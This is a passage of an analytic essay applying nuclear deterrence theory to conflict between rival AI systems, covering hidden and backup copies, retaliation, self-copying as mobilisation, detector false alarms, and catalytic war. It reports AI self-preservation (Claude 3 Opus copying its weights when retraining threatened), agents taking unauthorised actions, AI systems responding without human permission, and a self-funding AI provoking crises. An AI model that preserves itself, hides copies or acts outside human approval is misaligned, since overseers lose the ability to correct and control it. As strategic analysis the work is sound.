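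Small models could help an AI system survive a first strike, but they would be weaker. A copy that runs on household devices doesn't need a data centre, and Zhou and Freeman note that there would be no central point from which to shut down a population of such copies. But they expect the population to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one surviving copy would take a month to become about a thousand, and the rival could use that month to improve its defences and hunt for survivors. A leading system would also have to rely on a smaller model instead of its most capable version, and the smaller model might not be able to get past the defences of a rival still at full strength. The smaller model might not share the original system's goals either, in which case the original would have been defeated even if the smaller model survived.

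An AI system usually runs on computers that someone else owns. Wohlstetter doubted that American missiles based in Europe would be of much use for retaliation if an allied government had to agree before anyone could fire them, because the allies might interpret the evidence differently or have different interests at stake. An AI system that survives a first strike but depends on a company's servers is in a weaker position, because the company can switch it off without its consent and would have good reason to if the system was about to attack someone.

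### Knowing whom to answer

A ballistic missile's flight path gives some idea of where it came from, but an attack on an AI system may pass through computers whose owners know nothing about it, and the attacker could imitate another system to get it blamed. Identifying the model that attacked may not help much either. If several companies use the same model, its copies may be working for different parties, only one of which attacked.

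Surviving copies of an AI system may not be sure that there was an attack. If a group of copies goes silent, the cause could be a power cut or a planned retirement by the developer. Forced retraining is even harder to recognise, because the retrained copies keep running. They might continue to answer messages and report no problems while pursuing the attacker's goals. Comparing weights would reveal the change, but a copy that only receives messages can't inspect the sender's weights.

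Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents in which humans lose control of AI may be impossible to detect or attribute, so monitoring alone isn't an adequate safeguard. A less severe case shows how tracing an incident to its source can mislead. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anyone who traced that activity to its source would presumably have found a government institute that had not ordered it.

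Doubt about the attacker's identity reduces the threat of retaliation, just as a shared flaw does. If the system with independent copies and a 52 percent chance of retaliating identifies the attacker correctly only 70 percent of the time, the attacker faces a 36 percent chance of retaliation. This is again below the 40 percent needed to deter it in Salib and Goldstein's game.

A system that can't tell who attacked it might threaten to strike every suspect. The attacker would then expect punishment, but so would the other suspects. A rival that expects to be punished for an attack it didn't make has less reason to hold back, and might even want to destroy the system's means of retaliation before someone else provokes a strike.

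Even if there are only two AI systems, the rival may not be responsible when one loses copies, because that system's own developer or a government could have deleted them. Surviving copies that blamed the rival for every loss might start a war over a decision made by humans.

### What an AI system can be threatened with

Retaliation deters an attacker only if it destroys something the attacker values more than what it gains by attacking. Wohlstetter thought people were too quick to assume that nuclear retaliation would do this. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, so its leaders might accept heavy losses if they thought the alternative was worse.

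AI systems could recover from retaliation much faster than human populations. Suppose retaliation destroys 99 percent of an attacker's copies, but the attacker keeps its computers and can double its copies every three days. It would be back to its original number in about 20 days. People also wouldn't regard newcomers as replacements for those who died, but for an AI system, losing copies is more like losing equipment, unless it values each copy for its own sake.

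An AI system would probably care much more about losing its goal than about survival itself. Uuk and colleagues explain the standard argument that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. On this view, survival matters only as a means to the goal. Some experimental evidence supports this. Air and colleagues recount a study by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, had learned from documents that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in the control condition. Claude 3 Opus appears to have responded to a threat to its values, though Uuk and colleagues consider the evidence for self-preservation weak because it comes from a few narrow experiments.

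The retaliation a rival can threaten depends on the AI system's goal. If a system wants to control as many computers as possible, a rival could retaliate by destroying enough of them that the system lost more than it gained by attacking. A system that wants to finish a particular project could fear sabotage, but only until the project was done. If a rival can't affect the goal, or the system has already achieved it, the system has nothing to lose from retaliation, and its rivals would have to rely on stopping its attack from succeeding.

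Even if the victim retaliates against the right target, the attacker may be able to repair the damage easily. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. Blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and shelters deep in rock to over a thousand. Backups protect an AI system much as those shelters would protect a city. If the attacker has stored copies of its weights and its work in many places, the victim would have to destroy them all or seize the computers the attacker runs on. Easy copying helps the victim survive, but it also helps the attacker recover from retaliation, so two systems that are both very hard to eliminate may have little to threaten each other with. They may still leave each other alone, but because neither can expect to win by attacking rather than because they fear retaliation.

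A system that cares about human welfare is vulnerable even if its rival can't reach any of its copies, because the rival could threaten to harm people, perhaps by attacking hospitals or power grids. If the rival doesn't care about people, the system can't make an equivalent threat.

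## Capabilities that reassure a rival and capabilities that threaten it

In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that weapons for destroying missiles (counterforce) tend to worsen a crisis, while weapons for killing civilians (countervalue) tend to calm one, even though the latter sound more dangerous to peace. A missile that can hurt only people gives its owner no reason to fire first, because firing it does not weaken the enemy's reply. A missile that can destroy other missiles is most useful before they launch, so its owner is tempted to fire first, and the enemy has reason to fear this.

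Schelling compared two secure retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, in which each side's population guarantees its good behaviour. He concluded that safeguards against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. He even thought Americans should hope that submarines were impossible to detect, because Moscow would have less reason to strike early if it knew its own were safe. But he thought they should still search hard for a way to detect them, in case the Soviet Union found one first.

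Exposed weapons, like the unprotected missiles that Ellsberg worried about, cause the same fear because they are mainly useful to the side that moves first.

Weapons that punish are harder to tell apart from weapons that disarm when the rivals are AI systems. A country's missiles are separate from its cities, but an AI system's computers may be both its means of striking back and the thing it values most. If so, a rival that threatens to destroy them as punishment is also threatening to disarm it. The closest equivalent to a weapon that only punishes would be an attack on something else the system values, such as a project it has spent years on. A very slow attack on the computers might also come close, since the victim would have time to strike back.

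### Why larger forces can be safer

Schelling's reasoning also implies that two large forces can be more stable than two small ones. Suppose a side needs 100 missiles left after an attack to punish the attacker adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. One attacking missile per target leaves half the force, two leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth.

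| Missiles the victim has | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacker's missiles per target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | over 800 | 2 |
| 800 | over 2,400 | 3 |

If both sides have 200 missiles, either can almost disarm the other. If both have 800, a side would have to build 1,600 more to do the same, which would be hard to do secretly. In general, a force of N missiles is safe from an attacker with fewer than N × log₂(N ÷ 100). Schelling said this calculation was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes, for example, that the attacker fires everything at once and can't see which targets it has missed.

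The result also depends on each missile attacking only one other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis warned that missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads could bring back strong incentives to strike first. Software could have the same effect. If each copy of an AI system could attack ten of its rival's copies, either side could disarm an equal rival unless each had more than about 100,000 copies. If one flaw exposed every copy, no number of copies would prevent this.

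### Jervis's two questions

Jervis wrote about the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He thought its severity depended on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

Robert Jervis split the question of whether attack or defense has the advantage into two parts. The first is whether it costs more than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether a side does better to attack or to wait with the forces it already has, which affects crises. The answers can differ. The superpowers couldn't defend their cities against nuclear missiles, yet neither gained by firing first if the other's submarines would survive to retaliate. So evidence that hackers can usually break into computers doesn't show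 that an AI system would gain by striking first, which also depends on whether the break-in would stop the victim from retaliating.

Jervis illustrates how offence and defence can differ with Woodrow Wilson's wish to arm merchant ships only with stern guns, so they could shoot at a pursuer but not start a fight. A similar AI capability might be a security program that can expel intruders from its owner's computers but can't operate anywhere else. When such differences are visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning by building offensive weapons.

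Combining the two questions gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises turn into wars. | Each side's defences worry the other somewhat, but both can be fairly secure. Jervis thought most of history was like this. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression may pay. An example is missile submarines that an enemy can easily hunt. | Doubly stable. An example is missile submarines that nobody can find. |

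States can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1914, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but Europe's armies believed the opposite and rushed to attack. Europe's navies, by contrast, knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, and they prepared to defend themselves. Two AI systems would have no past wars of their own to help them correct such mistakes.

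*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states do worst when offence has a middling advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks. This contradicts the common view that states always do worse as offence gets stronger. In the model, if offence is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This would do little to reassure an AI system, which could be permanently destroyed even in a quick war that does little damage overall.

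### Sorting AI capabilities

Most of the capabilities that would matter between two AI systems can both reassure and threaten:

| Capability | How it can reassure | How it can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | The owner can repair its own software | The owner can break into its rival |
| Patching flaws | Reserve copies survive, so their owner has less reason to hurry | The rival may lose its means of retaliating |
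| Persuading or corrupting another system | The owner can test its own copies for weaknesses | The rival's copies may change sides without anyone noticing |
| Hiding copies | The reserve survives an attack | Copies hidden inside the rival's computers can attack without warning |
| Acquiring computers | The owner has room for a reserve | The owner has a larger attacking force |

Whether patching threatens a rival depends on what the owner protects. Jervis notes that some arms controllers opposed anti-missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Defending the missiles preserved a state's ability to retaliate, while defending the cities could let it attack without fearing retaliation. Similarly, an AI system that protects only its reserve copies does not threaten its rival, but one that makes everything it values invulnerable may.

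The ability to corrupt another AI system most resembles the ability to hunt submarines. Its main use in a conflict is disarming the rival, so a peaceful system could try to reassure others by giving it up. But Jervis noted that a state has to study submarine hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe. An AI system has the same reason to study how someone might corrupt its copies.

Hidden copies of an AI system, like missile submarines, could help it survive a first strike without threatening its rival's ability to survive one, provided that the copies stay off the rival's computers. The rival would find it hard to check where they are, though.

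Acquiring computers resembles building railways near a border. Such railways worried governments before the First World War because they could carry armies. Jervis observes that these projects alarm others more when they have no commercial value. An AI system that rents computers to serve customers would therefore cause less alarm than one that leaves them idle, although it could switch those computers to another use within minutes.

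### Who gains when flaw-finding improves

Searching for software flaws serves both offence and defence, so it fails Jervis's test of whether the two can be told apart. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model also wrote many *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in.

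Whether attackers or defenders benefit may depend on how good both have become. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models, growing investment by both sides favours offence at low levels and defence at high levels. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender hasn't repaired.

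| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds, better flaw-finding helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Otherwise the attacker keeps gaining. Even one unrepaired flaw may be enough to let the attacker in. In the bottom row, a defender that repairs everything it finds still has a 63 percent chance of leaving the attacker a way in.

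Removing unnecessary code helps because it leaves fewer flaws to find, and it is one of the few AI security capabilities that are hard to turn into an attack. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports on Anthropic's use of Claude for this purpose in 25 open-source projects.

In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI repair of software flaws kept up fairly well with discovery. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one system found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent. Outside contests, discovery has since outpaced repair. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The company had found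 over 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but people had been able to check only about 6,000.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May report on its programme to secure critical software, stated that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The gap had widened by November, when *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 marked as fixed. It also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

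These figures make repair look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners fix in their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The delay seems to come largely from human checking and overstretched volunteers, and an AI system that maintained its own software might avoid both. But Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite a series of outages at large organisations as a sign that hurried patches are breaking things.

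Attacks on software flaws have increased, but less than the discovery of flaws has. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in that period, up from 10.5 in 2025. Attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers rose only from eight to 11 a month. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from flaws that were already public but that users hadn't yet patched.

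Anthropic expects software to eventually become far safer, after a risky period. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) makes the same forecast on Google's behalf. Both companies sell security tools, and *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the forecast. In its model, an attacker gains more from improving its own AI when the defender invests more in AI, so the defender's early advantage can shrink.

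In 2026, Anthropic gave human defenders its strongest flaw-finder before releasing it widely. Two rival AI systems would also lack this kind of head start, because each would be searching the other's software with its best abilities from the beginning. For now, this probably puts them close to Jervis's doubly dangerous world. Fast automatic repair could shift the advantage to defence, though offence and defence would still look alike. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports giving repair priority. In its model, when attacks take very few resources, the defender does best to put all its extra investment into responding faster rather than finding more flaws.

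### Copying as mobilisation

In 1914, each side believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Mobilising made sense for a country that feared invasion, but it also prepared that country to invade. Similarly, an AI system at risk of deletion has good reason to make more copies of itself, but those copies can also attack, and its rival may be safe only if it acts before they are ready.

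Schelling's missile arithmetic, applied to copies of AI systems, shows how one side's growth could give the other a motive for preventive attack. Suppose A and B have 200 copies each, and each needs 100 survivors to retaliate. Either can almost disarm the other. If A doubles to 400, B would need over 800 copies to disarm A, while A would still need only a little over 200 to disarm B. B would lose its chance of a successful first strike and become vulnerable to one from A. B therefore has a motive to attack before A doubles, and A can double in the time it takes to copy some files.

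If B had doubled as well, neither side could disarm the other, and further copying would make both safer. The danger comes from one side starting earlier. If both double at the same speed, the later side stays exposed until it has enough copies to outweigh the other's lead:

| Head start | Copies the later side needs to be safe |
|---|---|
| None | more than 200 |
| One doubling | more than 400 |
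| Two doublings | more than 1,600 |
| Three doublings | more than 25,600 |

If copies doubled every hour, a side that started copying one hour late would be exposed for about two hours, and one that started three hours late would be exposed for about ten. A small delay in noticing a rival's copying could therefore leave a side exposed for much longer.

Copying is most likely to calm a crisis if both systems made their copies before it began, at a similar pace, and if an attacker would have to destroy the copies one by one. Storing the new copies instead of running them also helps, because the rival has less to fear from copies that can't attack yet, but stored copies alone would do little to deter the rival.

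Good defences make a rival's ability to copy itself less threatening. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several layers of security before the defender detects them. A few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attacks. For example, if each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten, three more layers offset a thousandfold increase. But in this model, an increase in attackers' speed relative to detection can have as large an effect as an exponential increase in their number.

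When an AI system copies itself, it worsens a crisis if the copying starts during the crisis, if the new copies are running and can reach the rival, or if they take computers that the rival needs. The effect is worst when all the copies share a flaw, because the extra copies then add to the attacking force without making the reserve any safer. The rival has more to fear and just as much chance of winning if it strikes first.

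A large force of running copies may also be too expensive to keep. Schelling saw this problem with bombers, which can stay in the air during an alert only until the fuel runs out and the crews tire. The enemy might wait for them to land, so their owner is tempted to attack while they are still up. Air and colleagues estimated that a single chip costs one to two dollars an hour, so running 10,000 small copies on one chip each would cost $240,000 to $480,000 a day. A system that could afford this for only a week would have a reason to use the copies before the week was over, and its rival would know it. Schelling recommended a less impressive form of readiness that a side could sustain for longer while it negotiated. For an AI system, that would mean keeping a modest reserve running all the time instead of assembling a huge one in an emergency.

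## Decision speed, warning and false alarms

An AI system that keeps a reserve running still has to know when to use it. It might watch for copies that stop answering, intruders in its computers, or a rival that suddenly rents more computers. Any such detector will miss some real attacks and raise some false alarms, which may lead the system to attack a rival that has done nothing. In his model, Schelling couldn't get fear to grow gradually between two calculating players who knew each other's basic risk, but he could once he gave them imperfect detectors.

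### Schelling's model of a warning system

R is the chance that a detector catches a real attack in time, and F is the chance that a false alarm makes its owner attack. With the same equipment, the owner can raise R only by acting on weaker evidence, which also raises F. A side's total chance of attacking is its basic risk plus F, minus the small overlap (basic risk × F).

Suppose an AI system can set its detector in three ways. With Schelling's payoffs, missing an attack costs it 0.5 (Both − Struck) and so does attacking needlessly (Peace − First), so the best setting is the one that makes the fewest mistakes overall:

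| Evidence required | Attacks missed | False alarms | Best if the chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 2% | below 13% |
| Moderate | 20% | 5% | 13% to 40% |
| Weak | 5% | 15% | above 40% |

Systems A and B each have a basic risk of 10 percent and require strong evidence. Each has an 11.8 percent total chance of attacking, so neither has a reason to change its setting. Then something raises A's basic risk to 12 percent. A's total rises to 13.8 percent, and B switches to moderate evidence. This raises B's total to 14.5 percent, so A switches too, and A's total rises to 16.4 percent. B is now more likely to attack A, although B's intentions never changed.

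The process stops there, because neither side would act on weak evidence unless its danger passed 40 percent. If the detectors can be set anywhere on a continuous scale instead of at three levels, the outcome depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose that A's chance of attacking rises by 2 points for every point that B's rises, and B's rises by 0.4 points for every point that A's rises. The process settles if the product of the two responses is below 1, which is Schelling's condition. Here the product is 0.8, so it settles, although a shock that adds one point to A's risk ends up adding five. If B responded by 0.6 instead, the product would be 1.2, and the danger would keep growing until one side attacked. The process can therefore settle even if one side responds strongly, provided the other responds weakly enough.

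Fear doesn't always spread this way. When B starts acting on weaker evidence, it also becomes harder to surprise, so A would gain less from attacking it by mistake. Schelling noted that this effect may be the stronger one, in which case A responds to a more nervous rival by demanding better evidence before it attacks.

### Why two equal sides might prefer no warning

Suppose two identical sides, each with a basic risk of 10 percent, can install a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and has a 5 percent chance of causing a needless one. An attacker gets 0.5 only if the victim's detector misses the attack. Each side's payoffs are:

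| | The rival has no detector | The rival has a detector |
|---|---|---|
| **This side has no detector** | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| **This side has a detector** | 0.83 | 0.73 |

A side gains about 0.02 by installing a detector, whatever its rival does. But if both install one, each gets 0.73, compared with 0.81 when neither does. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Schelling concluded that if both sides must have the same system, two equally dangerous sides do best to agree on having no warning system.

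Each side is as likely to make a surprise attack as to suffer one, and it gains as much from the first as it loses from the second. These gains and losses cancel out, so each side's payoff is (1 − P)², the chance that nobody attacks, where P is each side's total chance of attacking. False alarms can only reduce this payoff.

Schelling gave two limits to this result. If a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, both sides would attack a rival that had no detector, so they need some warning to keep the peace. And if one side's basic risk is much higher than the other's, the side with the lower risk may want detectors even though its rival would get them too. The model also treats the basic risk as fixed, but a rival that attacks only when it expects to succeed would attack less often if it faced a good detector. Deterring such rivals is a large part of what warning systems are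 for.

Each side would also struggle to check that the other was keeping such a bargain. R and F depend largely on rules for future decisions, which a rival can't photograph, such as how long to wait for certainty. AI systems could change these rules within moments of promising not to.

### What speed changes

Schelling observed in a footnote that false alarms accumulate over time, whereas a system can miss an attack only when one occurs. If a system checks for an attack every second, and each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will have a false alarm about every 12 days on average.

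The system's best response to an alarm depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100, while real attacks happen on one day in 10,000. When the alarm goes off, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 percent, so a system with a critical risk of 10 percent should wait. If a second detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, also goes off, the chance rises to about 50 percent and the system should attack. If the second detector stays quiet, the chance falls back to about one in 10,000. The second check can therefore determine whether the system attacks, but a fast attack by the other side may leave no time for it.

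Speed can also remove humans from the decision to respond to an alarm. If an attack might delete most of a system's copies within a minute, its developer would have to let the system respond without permission or accept that permission would come too late. Waiting for human approval is useful here because it gives other evidence time to arrive.

But speed creates pressure only if waiting puts a side at a disadvantage. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that wars are caused by decisions, not accidents. If a side loses nothing by striking an hour later, it can use that hour to find out whether the alarm was real. His example was the bombers that the Air Force kept flying so that an attack on their bases couldn't destroy them. Flying armed bombers around the clock probably leads to more accidents, but it might still make accidental war less likely, because a country with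 bombers safely in the air doesn't have to react at once to an ambiguous signal. The enemy knows this, so it can be less jumpy too.

The same holds for an AI system with a protected reserve. Suppose a system thinks an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real. If its rival could delete every copy of it, its critical risk might be only 10 percent, so it should attack. If a reserve raises its critical risk to 91 percent, it should wait. The reserve removes the need to hurry, even though the rival's attack would be just as fast.

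How many copies an AI system loses while checking a warning depends on how long the check takes compared with the attack. If a rival needs an hour to find and delete all the copies one by one, the system loses about 0.3 percent of them during a ten-second check. If the copies share a flaw that lets the rival delete them all in five seconds, it loses all of them during the same check. These proportions would stay the same if attacking, detecting and checking all became a hundred times faster, but humans would still take minutes to approve anything.

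Faster systems can also think more before they act. In ten seconds, an AI system might run thousands of copies that each consider a different innocent explanation for an alarm, which no human commander could do. This is a good reason to doubt that speed alone makes AI systems reckless. However, more thinking only helps a system interpret the evidence it already has. If the deciding fact is in a distant computer's logs or a human's reply to a message, thinking faster does not make it arrive sooner. A rival could also use the extra thinking to work out which deception would be most convincing.

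*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, also doubts the idea of a "flash war" that machines start before people can intervene. It argues that wars are so rare in historical data that an algorithm trained on that data would tend to interpret a rival's extra surveillance as routine. In 2023 CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 experienced national security professionals, randomly divided into a group that knew how much AI the rival state used and a group that didn't. The groups' initial responses showed no statistically significant difference, but with so few players, the games could have missed a modest effect. The players were also humans who had time to discuss each move, so the result is weak evidence about two AI systems that can answer each other in seconds. The argument about rare wars is more useful, but it applies only to a system that gives proper weight to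 the rarity of attacks, which a system tuned never to miss an attack would not do.

### False alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. The command launched about ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the screens against raw data from the warning satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. They had time to check because a Soviet missile would have needed about half an hour to arrive.

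In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not check the report against ground radars, which would not detect any missiles for several more minutes. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that the system was too new to trust, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov's case supports the view that more thinking helps, since he reached the right answer before any new evidence came in. But he relied on knowledge from outside the warning system, and a copy of the same software might not have caught the error, however fast it ran.

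In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, computers reacted to one another with nobody in between. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the sudden drop within half an hour. US market regulators traced the crash to a fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This resembles Schelling's runaway case, in which each side's sensible response to the other makes matters worse.

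A five-second pause stopped the fall. The exchange where the contracts traded automatically halted trading when prices were about to drop too far, and buyers returned when trading resumed. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from their earlier level. Two rival AI systems would have neither protection unless someone else supplied it, because there is no exchange between them to impose a pause and nobody can cancel a deletion as the exchanges cancelled trades.

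Even a trained human crew may fire without checking its target if waiting looks deadly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was defending an aircraft carrier against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, fired at two of the carrier's jets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes two missiles launched between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. One hit its target, and the other passed within a plane length or two of the second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that helps ships recognise friendly aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, and observers on the cruiser thought every friendly plane had already landed. The radio message "Stop shooting at us" came only after the firing had begun. The crew mistakenly believed that their means of telling friends from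 enemies was working. An AI system that didn't know its detector had failed would be in the same position, with even less time to find out.

When an alarm has put both sides on high alert, each waits for the other to stand down, because the first to do so is exposed to a rival still ready to attack. Schelling thought they would need a way to stand down together, preferably one worked out beforehand. Two AI systems that had each started thousands of extra copies would have the same problem, and the longer they waited, the greater the chance of another false alarm.

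### When a third party causes the alarm

A third party might raise a false alarm on purpose to provoke two rivals into fighting, which is called a *catalytic war*. Schelling credited Arthur Lee Burns, whose *Rationale of Catalytic War* appeared in 1959, with analysing how this could happen. It requires rivals who already suspect each other and an act whose author is unclear, such as an explosion that either side could have caused.

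The provoker only has to raise its victim's estimate of the probability of an attack above the critical risk, which can be well below 50 percent. A system with a critical risk of 10 percent might go to war over a forgery that it thinks is probably a fake. If the system's reserves have raised its critical risk to 91 percent, the forgery has to be almost completely convincing. Secure reserves therefore protect against provocation as well as accidents.

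Schelling also described a milder third-party problem, in which two armed watchmen patrol the same building in the dark and each may shoot the other, mistaking him for a burglar. Both would be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to shoot, but the possibility of a real burglar makes such an agreement harder. Two AI systems that guard overlapping networks against hackers would be in much the same situation, since each could mistake the other's searches for an intrusion.

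Nuclear policy analyst Panda suggests in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that the third party could be an AI that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computers and keeps running without human help. Even if war weren't its goal, it might find a crisis between two nuclear-armed states useful, for example if they were competing to regulate the computers it ran on.

Such a system wouldn't need access to nuclear weapons. Panda imagines it posing online as an independent analyst of one state's missiles, earning the trust of journalists and the other state's intelligence service, and then, during a crisis, publishing fake evidence that the missiles had moved to a forward base. It could also pay militias to start fighting along a disputed border, or send false messages from one government to the other. Even catching it might not calm the crisis, because a frightened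 government could conclude that its rival was controlling the AI.

Panda presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The motive is the weakest part of the argument. A self-funding AI depends on electricity, working data centres and a supply of chips, all of which a nuclear war would threaten. A limited crisis would suit it better, but it would have to be confident that the crisis would stay limited. A third AI system that set two rival AI systems against each other would have a clearer motive, because their war could weaken both of its competitors without damaging the power grid. Its main risk would be that they found out and joined forces against it.

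An AI can also provoke a government unintentionally. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, argues that an OpenAI model's hacking of Australian government servers showed that AI could cause hostile acts with no political decision behind them. A government already expecting an attack might well have looked for a political decision behind the hacking anyway.

Widespread forgery may also make people stop believing anything. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). A leader who distrusts every report is harder to provoke, but may ignore a true message that an alarm was false.

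### The Chinese ship

A month later, on 18 September, CNN reported a false alarm at Bradley's own command (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). It had happened in the spring, during the American war with Iran. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept based on CNN's story, presented the incident as a real doomsday scenario that the technology industry was ignoring in favour of imaginary ones.

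Four anonymous sources told CNN that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start, after looking more closely at the report.

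Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look reliable. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations command answered its questions.

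One of the four sources, Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), claims in its title that the incident almost started a war. It reprints a more cautious passage from CNN, which says that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked growing into an armed conflict. That is fair, but a conflict would still have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, and neither government to back down. Nobody involved feared a Chinese attack, so the incident wasn't a case of reciprocal fear.

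People, not an AI system, ordered the interception, and Biddle rightly stresses that the model was working under direct human supervision. The incident is better evidence about warning than about machines starting wars. The report had passed through AI twice, but the second pass only improved the presentation, though it might have looked like further analysis. The real second check came when officials went back to the underlying intelligence, much as the officers did in 1979. They had time because sending aircraft and a boarding party to a ship takes a while, and the ship was not about to attack anyone.

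## Whether safety from all-out attack invites smaller attacks

Secure reserves give an AI system less reason to overreact to an alarm and give its rivals less reason to attack it. But they may also encourage smaller attacks, because two rivals who are sure that neither will start an all-out war can harm each other in smaller ways with little fear of escalation. Strategists call this the *stability–instability paradox*.

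In 1954 the military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited wars of local aggression more likely, as Krepon recounts in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. Glenn Snyder developed the argument in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, dates the essay to 1961, though his own footnote gives 1965. He may have confused it with Snyder's 1961 book, which observed that Moscow could undertake "a range of minor ventures" with impunity.

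The argument has four steps:

1. Neither side can win an all-out war, because the other would strike back.
2. Both sides know this.
3. So neither expects the other to answer a limited attack with an all-out one.
4. Limited attacks therefore carry little risk, and a side with something to gain from one is more likely to make it.

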